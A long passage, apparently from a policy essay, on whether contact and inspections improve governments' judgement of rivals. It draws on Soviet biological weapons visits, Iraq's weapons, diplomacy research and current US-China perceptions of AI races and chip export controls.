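The two sides eventually agreed to visits, and American and British experts toured Biopreparat sites in January 1991. An American team member told PBS that Soviet officials had first stonewalled them in London for two weeks. According to Hoffman, the experts came away more suspicious. The visits improved Western judgement and damaged trust, as candid contact should if the other side has something to hide.

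A Soviet team, including Alibek, made the return trip that December. Army officers showed the team satellite photographs of a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick, possibly a chamber for testing weapons. Before the team left, the head of Biopreparat told one member to "come back with evidence" of American weapons.

Soviet visitors to Fort Detrick asked to see a round building and found a heap of grey powder inside. The Americans said it was salt for icy roads, and a Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began pulling down ceiling tiles. The Americans had two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, while the Soviet programme had about 2,000.

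At first the visitors took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. One officer called the whole trip "eyewash". But Alibek noticed rusty door fittings at Dugway, a former test site in Utah. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where the Americans had once made biological agents, he saw dust on the floor around the waste tanks and picked up a notebook with entries from 1973. The Americans could easily have rehearsed their answers, but faking nearly twenty years of neglect at several large sites would have been much harder. Alibek's doubts about the American threat grew as he travelled. He resigned in 1992 and moved to the United States.

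Alibek's memoir calls for some caution. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he overstated Soviet production, though Smithson notes that later visitors found enormous capacity. Alibek also describes plans to put anthrax on SS-18 missiles, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed such a weapon. These disputes concern Soviet capabilities. Alibek is a more useful witness on what people in Biopreparat believed, although he wrote after he defected.

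The visits did not lead to lasting inspection. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement on access. The agreement included reciprocal visits, which Davis considers a mistake because the United States and Britain had no weapons programme to show. Russia asked to visit American commercial and military sites, knowing that Washington would refuse, and used the refusals to claim that the Americans were hiding something. Talks ended in 1996, and three Russian military laboratories stayed closed.

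Access worked better where it came with money and lasted for years. Western programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which gave outsiders regular entry. Leitenberg accepts that these sites moved to legitimate work.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, United Nations (UN) inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was much further along than American intelligence had thought. Iraq hid its biological programme for longer, but by 1995 inspectors had forced it to admit that it had made and weaponised biological agents. Smithson regards this as proof that inspections can work even for biology, where the equipment also has civilian uses and the outside of a building reveals little about the work inside.

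The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return for nearly four years. Washington also had no embassy in Baghdad. Analysts had only satellite images, exiles, reports from other governments and what the inspectors had learned earlier. They knew that Iraq had failed to account for some of its old stocks, and they extrapolated from that.

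In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi exile in Germany, known as Curveball, who described mobile germ laboratories. He had made the story up, and the Germans would not let American intelligence officers question him.

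The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by about 1996. It also judged that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some of this work once sanctions ended. Western governments had overlooked a Soviet biological programme with 65,000 staff, and later went to war partly over an Iraqi programme that had employed about 500 people and no longer existed.

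A commission appointed by President Bush concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had begun by assuming Iraq was armed and had, in effect, asked for proof that it wasn't. When they found little evidence of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi deception. The commission found no sign that political pressure had altered the agencies' conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how the White House used them.

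Saddam made the error easier to make. Smithson, drawing on the Survey Group's report, writes that Saddam saw Iran as Iraq's main enemy. In 1984 he had told his officers that a threat could be worth more than an attack, since bombing an enemy might achieve 40% while holding the weapon in his face achieved 60%. By 2002 he needed the United States to believe that he had no weapons, but he preferred Iran to suspect that he might have them. He could not easily send the two governments different messages, because each could hear what he told the other.

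The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts less weight on Iran. In her account, Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past cheating would bring more punishment instead of relief, and they struggled to make frightened subordinates cooperate with inspectors. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret in 1991 without keeping convincing records, so even a sincere official would have had trouble proving that the weapons were gone.

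Renewed inspections were starting to supply the missing evidence. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, asked for several more months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

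A simple calculation shows why time mattered. Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks a round of inspections would have a 70% chance of finding them if they existed. If the first round finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 73%

After one round finds nothing, the official is still fairly sure that Iraq has a secret weapons programme. If two more independent rounds also find nothing, the official's estimate falls to 45% and then to 20%. But an official who believes Iraq hides things so well that each round has only a 10% chance of finding them would still be 87% sure after all three.

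More inspections would therefore probably have changed the agencies' judgement, given time and some willingness to doubt Iraq's skill at hiding weapons. They might not have changed the decision to invade, since the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. If inspectors had stayed after 1998, analysts would at least have had fewer old questions to answer by guessing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

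Writers on AI policy often turn to nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and collected the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms develop much of it, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI can teach us something.

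Biology's dual uses make it a closer match for AI than the atomic bomb is, since a fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. But inspectors in Iraq could look for specific weapons, such as bombs filled with anthrax, which have no peaceful purpose and which the treaty banned. Inspectors in a data centre would have no equivalent to look for, because there is no agreed list of forbidden AI systems.

A bigger difference is that companies develop AI commercially, whereas states ran all three of these weapons programmes and tried to keep them secret. AI companies advertise their products, recruit abroad and raise money from investors, which gives foreigners far more information than the Allies had in 1941. Much of that information is marketing, though, and companies hide their best methods from competitors as well as governments. A real civilian business can also cover military work, as Biopreparat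 did. But an analyst who treated Biopreparat as typical would conclude that every AI company hid a weapons programme, and visiting the companies' sales offices could not disprove it.

Private ownership would also complicate mutual inspection. Russia's demand to see American commercial sites was one reason the talks of the 1990s failed, although the dispute centred on three closed military laboratories.

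Outsiders can test released AI models for themselves, but they had no way to test a German reactor in 1941. A complete misjudgement of a rival's general level is therefore less likely now, though these tests reveal little about models kept private. Silence, however, is harder to interpret than it was for Flyorov. In 1942, physicists who stopped publishing on fission were probably working on a weapon, whereas an AI laboratory may stop publishing simply because its methods have become valuable.

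Ovchinnikov's tactic could work in AI with little change. The scientists and companies that know the technology best may also gain the most from warning about a rival, because fear brings them money or lighter rules. Their warnings may still be true, but a government would do well to check them with people who don't stand to gain from the answer.

AI work also leaves less physical evidence. In 1991 Alibek could infer from dust, rust and an old notebook that work had stopped long before. Chips can switch to other work overnight without leaving such traces, so a laboratory that ended dangerous work last month may look just like one that is still doing it.

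## Does more contact reliably improve judgement of a rival?

Friendly governments trade, open embassies and exchange students, and they rarely fight each other. A simple comparison would therefore link contact with peace even if contact did nothing to prevent war. Peace may instead produce the contact, which researchers call reverse causation. Famous cases don't solve this problem, because people remember them for how they turned out.

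### Do states that talk more fight less?

Scholars have argued longest about trade. In the 1990s John Oneal and Bruce Russett found fewer military disputes between states that depended more on trade with each other. Katherine Barbieri, using data from 1870 to 1938, found more disputes between the most interdependent states. In 2004 three other researchers accounted for how conflict reduces trade, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Oneal, Russett and a colleague replied in 2010 with new estimates that showed the benefit again. Even clear evidence that trade reduces disputes would not show that it improves judgement, because trade also gives states something to lose by fighting.

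If trouble brings leaders together, research on summits will make them look less useful than they are. *Summit Meetings* (Druckman and Wallensteen, 2017) counted just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. The leaders met more often in years with more armed conflicts around the world (a correlation of 0.49), and the two countries' own wars did not become less frequent afterwards. The study also counts a ten-minute chat the same as a three-day conference. Leaders may also have personal reasons to meet. *Cold War Tango*, a study of when American and Soviet leaders sought summits, found that their job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. The first global dataset of leaders' foreign visits appeared only in 2025, and *When heads of government and state (HOGS) fly* (Moyer, Meisel and colleagues, 2025) says that the effects of such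 visits remain under-investigated.

A better test needs contact that changes for reasons unrelated to how well two countries get on. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, used the State Department's practice of replacing ambassadors about every three years. An ambassador who arrived in 1990 would probably leave in 1993, whatever had happened to relations by then. Malis predicted departures from arrival dates and checked whether disputes were more common in years when a departure was due. The data covered 6,279 cases from 1960 to 2010, each case being one country in one year.

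A change of ambassador raised the chance of a new militarised dispute with the United States by an estimated 2.2 percentage points, a large effect given that such disputes began in only about 1% of years without a change. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be close to zero or above four points. A simple regression gave a lower estimate of 0.9 points, perhaps because Washington avoids leaving a post empty when it expects trouble. An ambassador's arrival predicted disputes three years later but not two or four years later, which makes a coincidence less likely.

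This is good evidence that diplomats help prevent conflict, but Malis doesn't think they do it mainly by improving judgement. In Malis's account, the ambassador is usually the American official keenest on good relations with the host country, and those relations have a less influential advocate during a handover. In 1994, for example, Ambassador James Blanchard persuaded the White House to limit the American salmon catch during a dispute with Canada. He left in spring 1996, the post stayed empty into 1997, and that May the Canadian coast guard seized American fishing boats. Washington already knew what Canada wanted, but nobody with enough influence was working on the dispute. Malis and Thrall (2025) add in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* that diplomats' influence depends on how much attention their political superiors are paying. An average across all countries may therefore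 be a poor guide to China, which presidents watch closely.

### Can people read each other in person?

*The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (Holmes, 2013) disputes the view that leaders' meetings are only cheap talk. Holmes draws on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when people do something and when they watch someone else do it. These cells might help one leader sense what another intends. *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition*, a philosophical critique, gives mirror neurons only a "fairly minimal role" in how people understand each other. People might still read each other well by other means, and experiments can test whether they do.

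*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment in which 334 people in Amsterdam played a game in pairs. Both players earned 8 if they cooperated and 4 if neither did, while a player who betrayed a cooperative partner earned 12 and left the partner with nothing. Among players who had not met beforehand, 21% cooperated. The rate was 43% after a two-minute conversation in which the rules banned promises, and 77% after two minutes of unrestricted talk. The researchers attribute about three quarters of the overall increase to players recognising whether their partner was cooperative.

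*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) pooled six similar experiments with about 700 participants. After talking for 10 to 30 minutes, people predicted their partners' choices better than chance, even though the partners had a reason to deceive them. One of the paper's three new experiments, taken alone, found no such ability.

People are much worse at catching lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combines results from 24,483 judges, found that they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, and tended to assume that others were honest. *Deception Detection Accuracy* reports much the same accuracy whether people meet in person, talk by phone or write to each other.

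The worked example shows how little a good impression should count. After the data-centre build-up, the government put the chance that its rival was aggressive at 36%. Suppose its leader then meets the rival's leader and judges him sincere. If leaders are as good at this as the average person in those experiments, an honest speaker gets this verdict 61% of the time and a liar 53%:

(0.53 × 0.355) ÷ (0.53 × 0.355 + 0.61 × 0.645) ≈ 32%

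This is just below the one-third threshold for restraint, but only because the estimate was already close to it. A leader who trusted the impression as much as a report from the candid channel would put the chance at 12% and feel far safer than the evidence justified.

Real leaders have more practice at lying than students do, and they often talk through interpreters. They also meet repeatedly and have staff who can check what they hear. The biggest difference may be that most students who promised to cooperate meant it, while a government most needs to recognise when a leader is making a false promise.

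In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) suggest that two leaders bond only when they are physically together, keep outsiders away, concentrate on the same thing and share a mood. When President Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in 1961, each learned where the other stood, but Kennedy said afterwards that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that this meeting encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the next year. If so, it led him to underestimate Kennedy. A successful meeting can also be dangerous, because in Wheeler's account leaders who have fully bonded stop calculating the risk that their trust is misplaced. That may benefit two peaceful leaders, but a leader who planned to deceive the other would also want that trust.

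### Meetings that helped

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s American participants argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet participants mostly disagreed at first. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also disagreed when the American defence secretary made the same argument in June 1967. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites.

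In a 1999 book, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet sources to argue that Pugwash and related meetings had helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. Some of the Soviet scientists who attended advised those leaders on weapons, so they could pass on the argument against defences. They also learned how Americans were likely to respond to a Soviet defence. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign the treaty limiting them. Its own system worked poorly, and an American one had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so it might have lost a race to build defences. Evangelista makes a good case that the scientists supplied the reasoning, but it is harder to show that the Soviet Union would not have signed without them.

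President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held four summits between 1985 and 1988. At Reykjavik in 1986 they spent much of the time without their advisers and parted without a deal because they disagreed about missile defence. Officials then worked out a treaty, signed in December 1987, that abolished a whole class of missiles. It required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many as the United States and to admit American inspectors. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have disliked those terms, so Reagan could judge Soviet intentions by much more than Gorbachev's manner.

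The summits probably helped Reagan see that Gorbachev wanted to end the nuclear competition. But they did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran throughout these years and which Gorbachev later denied. A leader who is sincere about one weapon can still lie about another, and friendly talks about the first may make the lie easier to believe.

### Meetings that misled

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in September 1938 to prevent a German attack on Czechoslovakia. After their first meeting he told his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler had already told his generals in May that he had decided to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. The Munich agreement gave Germany the country's border regions, and Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later. Chamberlain also had military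 reasons to avoid war that autumn, so misplaced trust only partly explains the agreement.

Chamberlain could have learned more from Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin than from Hitler. Kleist, a conservative opponent of Hitler, came to London in August 1938 and warned officials that Hitler was set on war. Chamberlain discounted the warning because Kleist clearly wanted Hitler overthrown. That was a sensible reason for caution, but Chamberlain was less cautious about Hitler, who had at least as strong a motive to mislead him.

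Germany and the Soviet Union had much broader contact after they signed their pact in August 1939. They divided Poland, traded Soviet grain and oil for German machinery, and showed each other's experts around weapons factories. The Soviet foreign minister visited Berlin in November 1940. The next month Hitler ordered his army to prepare an invasion. Stalin's spies warned him repeatedly, but he expected Germany to make demands before it attacked, and the Germans encouraged this belief by planting rumours of an ultimatum. Soviet trains were still carrying supplies to Germany in the last hours before the attack on 22 June 1941. Many of the Germans who handled this trade, like most Egyptian officers in 1973, could honestly have said that nothing was wrong.

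President George W. Bush's reading of Vladimir Putin is harder to assess. After their first meeting, in June 2001, Bush called him trustworthy and said he had got "a sense of his soul". Critics have since treated the remark as naive, but Putin helped the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and accepted American bases in Central Asia. Russia invaded Georgia seven years after the meeting and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine more than twenty years after it. Bush may have been fooled, or he may have judged Putin fairly well and Putin's aims changed later.

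### Did engagement mislead Americans about China?

From the 1970s until about 2017, American governments pursued closer ties with China, a policy known as engagement. In a 2018 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both served under President Obama, argued that American policymakers had wrongly expected trade, diplomacy and cultural ties to open up China's economy and politics and lead it to accept the American-led order. They also argued that policymakers had been slow to notice that this wasn't happening. If they are right, decades of contact involving thousands of officials, scholars and businesspeople failed to correct a basic error.

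The magazine published several replies that summer. J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, denied that engagement had been meant to remake China's political system. Thomas Christensen and Patricia Kim argued that engagement had improved Chinese behaviour on some issues, including Iran and North Korea. Joseph Nye thought it was too early to call the policy a failure. Aaron Friedberg mostly agreed with Campbell and Ratner, and said signs of China's direction had been visible for years. In 2019 Alastair Iain Johnston argued that critics had misdescribed both the policy's aims and China's record.

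Much of this dispute is about whether contact changed China, but a policy could fail to liberalise a country and still teach outsiders a great deal about it. Friedberg's reply is the most awkward for supporters of contact, because he suggests that Americans had the information and explained it away. Some had a motive to do so, since their businesses or research depended on good relations. But an optimistic forecast made in 2000 was not necessarily a misreading of China's intentions at the time, because later leaders made choices that nobody could have observed then.

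Campbell and Ratner later worked for President Biden, whose administration combined competition with talks. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, interviewed 33 of its former officials and concluded that the competition would have been more dangerous without diplomacy. They report that the White House used dialogue to reduce misperception, without expecting it to end the rivalry. But their main sources were assessing their own work, and the Chinese records that could test this conclusion remain closed.

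The second Trump administration has relied more on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. In *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*, Medeiros, who handled Asia policy for Obama, compares this to the old engagement approach and doubts it will last. He warns that Trump and Xi each believe they could hurt the other's economy more than their own. They can't both be right, and cordial summits may not give either of them a reason to find out which of them is wrong.

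### The case for keeping apart

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that close ties give states more occasions to quarrel. In August 1986 the FBI arrested a Soviet physicist in New York for spying, and a week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter in Moscow. The dispute held up plans for a summit until late September, when the two governments settled it and announced the Reykjavik meeting. Without physicists and reporters in each other's countries, they would have avoided this dispute but would still have had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Cutting visas might spare the United States and China some arrests and expulsions, but it would not remove the dispute over Taiwan or the warships around it.

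Visits also leak secrets. Gus Weiss, a White House official, recalled that a Soviet visitor to Boeing in the 1970s had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Sometimes the visitors reveal their own secrets. The German general Heinz Guderian wrote that a Soviet delegation in spring 1941 refused to believe that the tank it was shown was Germany's heaviest. German officials concluded, correctly, that the Soviets had a heavier one.

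The need to protect secrets is a good reason to keep foreigners out of a tank factory or away from the files that contain an advanced AI model, but a weak reason to keep out a historian or a student of Chinese politics, who is unlikely to learn anything of military value. However, the places with the most secrets also tend to contain the best evidence of what a government is planning, so some of the most useful contact will always carry the greatest risk of exposing secrets.

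### When contact informs

The lie-detection figures suggest that who takes part matters much more than the number of meetings. Suppose a hundred Americans each meet a different Chinese official and independently judge whether that official is sincere. If all the officials are sincere, about 61 will be judged so. Combining all hundred verdicts lowers the estimate in the worked example from 36% to about 13%, close to the 12% reached after a single "defensive" report from the candid channel.

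Even this holds only if the hundred impressions are independent. If every official repeats the same briefing, the hundredth meeting adds almost nothing. Even without any such coordination, a visitor who meets only professors in Washington and Boston may hear the same opinion many times. Wang Jisi, who wrote *Breaking the Ice* with Kennedy, tries to visit the United States about every six months because he thinks he would otherwise stop understanding it. But in a talk published by Pekingnology as *Between Trust and Tension* (2025), he admits that he never got to know many farmers, taxi drivers or low-paid workers, and that this led him to misjudge American politics.

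Access to people who know the answer is harder to arrange. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were useful because they understood the weapons and could reach their leaders. A government can keep such people at home or tell them what to say, so their hosts need ways to check what they hear. The hosts can ask about things they already know from other sources, compare notes with allies who have met the same people, and see whether the government's later actions fit what its visitors said. The best checks, such as the missile inspections agreed in 1987, would expose a lying government without doing much harm to an honest one.

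Holmes and Wheeler think leaders need privacy to form a personal bond, but meeting in private also excludes the advisers who might notice a false claim. One solution is to let the leaders talk alone and have people who did not attend judge the results. Those people must be free to disagree with their leader. In March 1941 the head of Soviet military intelligence sent Stalin detailed reports of German plans to invade, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation.

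## Are Washington and Beijing misreading each other's AI programmes?

Many American politicians and executives believe that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Many in Beijing think that the United States wants to contain China by cutting off its supply of chips, and that American AI companies serve their government. Public evidence is good enough to test parts of both beliefs.

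### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American fears grew after 2017, when China's cabinet published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after. President Trump has expressed a similar view of the race: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

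Talk of a race conflates several claims. A Chinese company may want to build AGI even if the government has not made it a national goal, and a government could pursue AGI without planning to dominate the world with it.

The evidence that China is pursuing AGI is strongest for its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) have all said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective, and notes that the state-owned Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan for AI. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models. By Raschka's figures, the best of them are about three months behind.

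None of this shows what China's leaders want. An executive who talks about AGI may attract engineers and investors, and a bank can lend to companies that make factory robots. China's AI companies have also spent far less than their American rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

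The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Officials do not mention AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy. They want AI to raise growth and help with the country's demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, they did promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but did not commit to any particular one. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an American reader might see a bid for superintelligence where a Chinese official meant widely useful software.

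A government racing in secret would also leave AGI out of its published plans, so the omission is fairly weak evidence. Diverting chips would be harder to hide. China's supply is limited, so a serious state project would probably have to take chips from companies that are using them, and those companies' customers would notice. Transformer finds no concerted move to pool computing power this way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, likewise saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project when they wrote in The Wire China in 2025. They also wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close.

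In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval but conclude more cautiously, from China's public statements and actions, that it "does not yet appear bent on racing".

These critics are less independent of one another than they may seem. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research paper behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, but they also cite other analysts who agree and an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

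Rendall and colleagues argue that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That argument has also become weaker. In October 2026, the month their paper appeared, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It had already begun to limit foreign travel by leading AI researchers.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public and do not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A suspicious American could still take the controls as a sign that China has something to hide, but a government might want such rules whether it was racing for superintelligence, copying American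 export controls or looking for something to trade away.

The hardest question is what China would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. China's interest in practical applications may therefore be partly a result of American export controls. A supporter of the controls could accept nearly everything critics say about China's current behaviour and still fear what its leaders would do if the controls were lifted.

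On the public evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese state is probably not running an all-out race for superintelligence.

### Who tells the story of a race?

American technology companies have often cited the threat from China when asking for money or lighter regulation. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on AI policy, and used it to support every proposal.

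Yuri Ovchinnikov used the same tactic in Soviet biology. Some companies, however, have reasons to play the threat down. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, has called export controls "misguided". Transformer's main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also supported RAND and CSET, two of the research organisations that the article says shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. Someone's funding is therefore a poor guide to their views on China.

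American officials have disagreed about the goal of the AI race. According to Transformer, members of the Biden administration worried that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to President Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, another Trump adviser, said winning meant getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. A Chinese analyst who hears all of them talk about winning might reasonably think they share a plan.

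The story of an AI race can also influence Chinese policy. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now. The Americans who had predicted a race would then seem to have been right.

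### Do American chip controls aim to contain China?

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, began judging applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions included non-military use, checks on customers and testing by an outside laboratory.

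Ten months later the government tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which the old controls on shipments did not prevent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to about 760 or more Nvidia H100 chips. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

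| Date | American measure | Chinese access to chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad controls on advanced computing and chipmaking | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter on paper | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce that system | Looser | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
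| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

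Chinese officials are right that the controls aim to slow Chinese AI. Morrison Foerster says they are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for advanced models, both military and civilian. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the new rule "sends a message" and would help protect America's lead. He also called China "our foremost enemy".

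It is less clear that the controls belong to a coordinated plan to hold back China as a whole. The US government issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, so Beijing could have seen it as deliberate pressure before the meeting. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to an American scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

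The scandal had also divided Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department then issued a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. Jervis found that governments overestimate how well their rivals coordinate, which seems relevant here.

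Chip controls cost American companies sales, so they show that Washington cares a good deal about Chinese AI, but not why. A government worried about Chinese weapons would restrict chips, and so would one determined to stop China from becoming rich. The January conditions, which allowed some civilian sales, are better evidence of motive, because a government that wanted only to cripple the Chinese economy would have had little reason to allow any. They probably became less reassuring when Washington tightened the rules again in November.

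The official wording may also have caused alarm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the kind of chips that the government had previously called advanced computing items. A Chinese analyst who took the label literally might conclude that Washington had announced a superintelligence programme.

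Some Chinese complaints are partly attempts to bargain. In October 2026 the United States told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing its powers to "suppress Chinese enterprises", but in the same statement urged it to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

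Chinese scholars usually give a less one-sided account of the problem. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian argues that talk of a race encourages policymakers to treat even defensive measures as offensive. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of Chinese commentary from May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes what amounts to a security dilemma over technological advantage. These scholars do not speak for the government and often write for foreigners, so the assessments that reach Xi may be harsher.

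### Are American AI companies arms of the state?

In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's best players of the board game Go. A 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power and "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

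They had some reason to think so. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Former investors and technology executives hold senior posts in the Trump administration. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that presenting AI as a contest with China wins American companies the backing of their own government.

But the companies also influence the government. Several AI companies and investors have funded campaigns against regulation, and Nvidia has lobbied against export controls. Companies that simply carried out Washington's wishes would not normally do this. The Pentagon contracts are also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres.

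The Chinese view may become more accurate than it is now. Patell and Guest note that the US government could buy powerful AI from companies that remain independent, and might become more closely involved with them later. A Chinese general planning for a war would have to assume that Washington could use whatever American laboratories had built, and an American general would have to assume the same about Beijing and DeepSeek.

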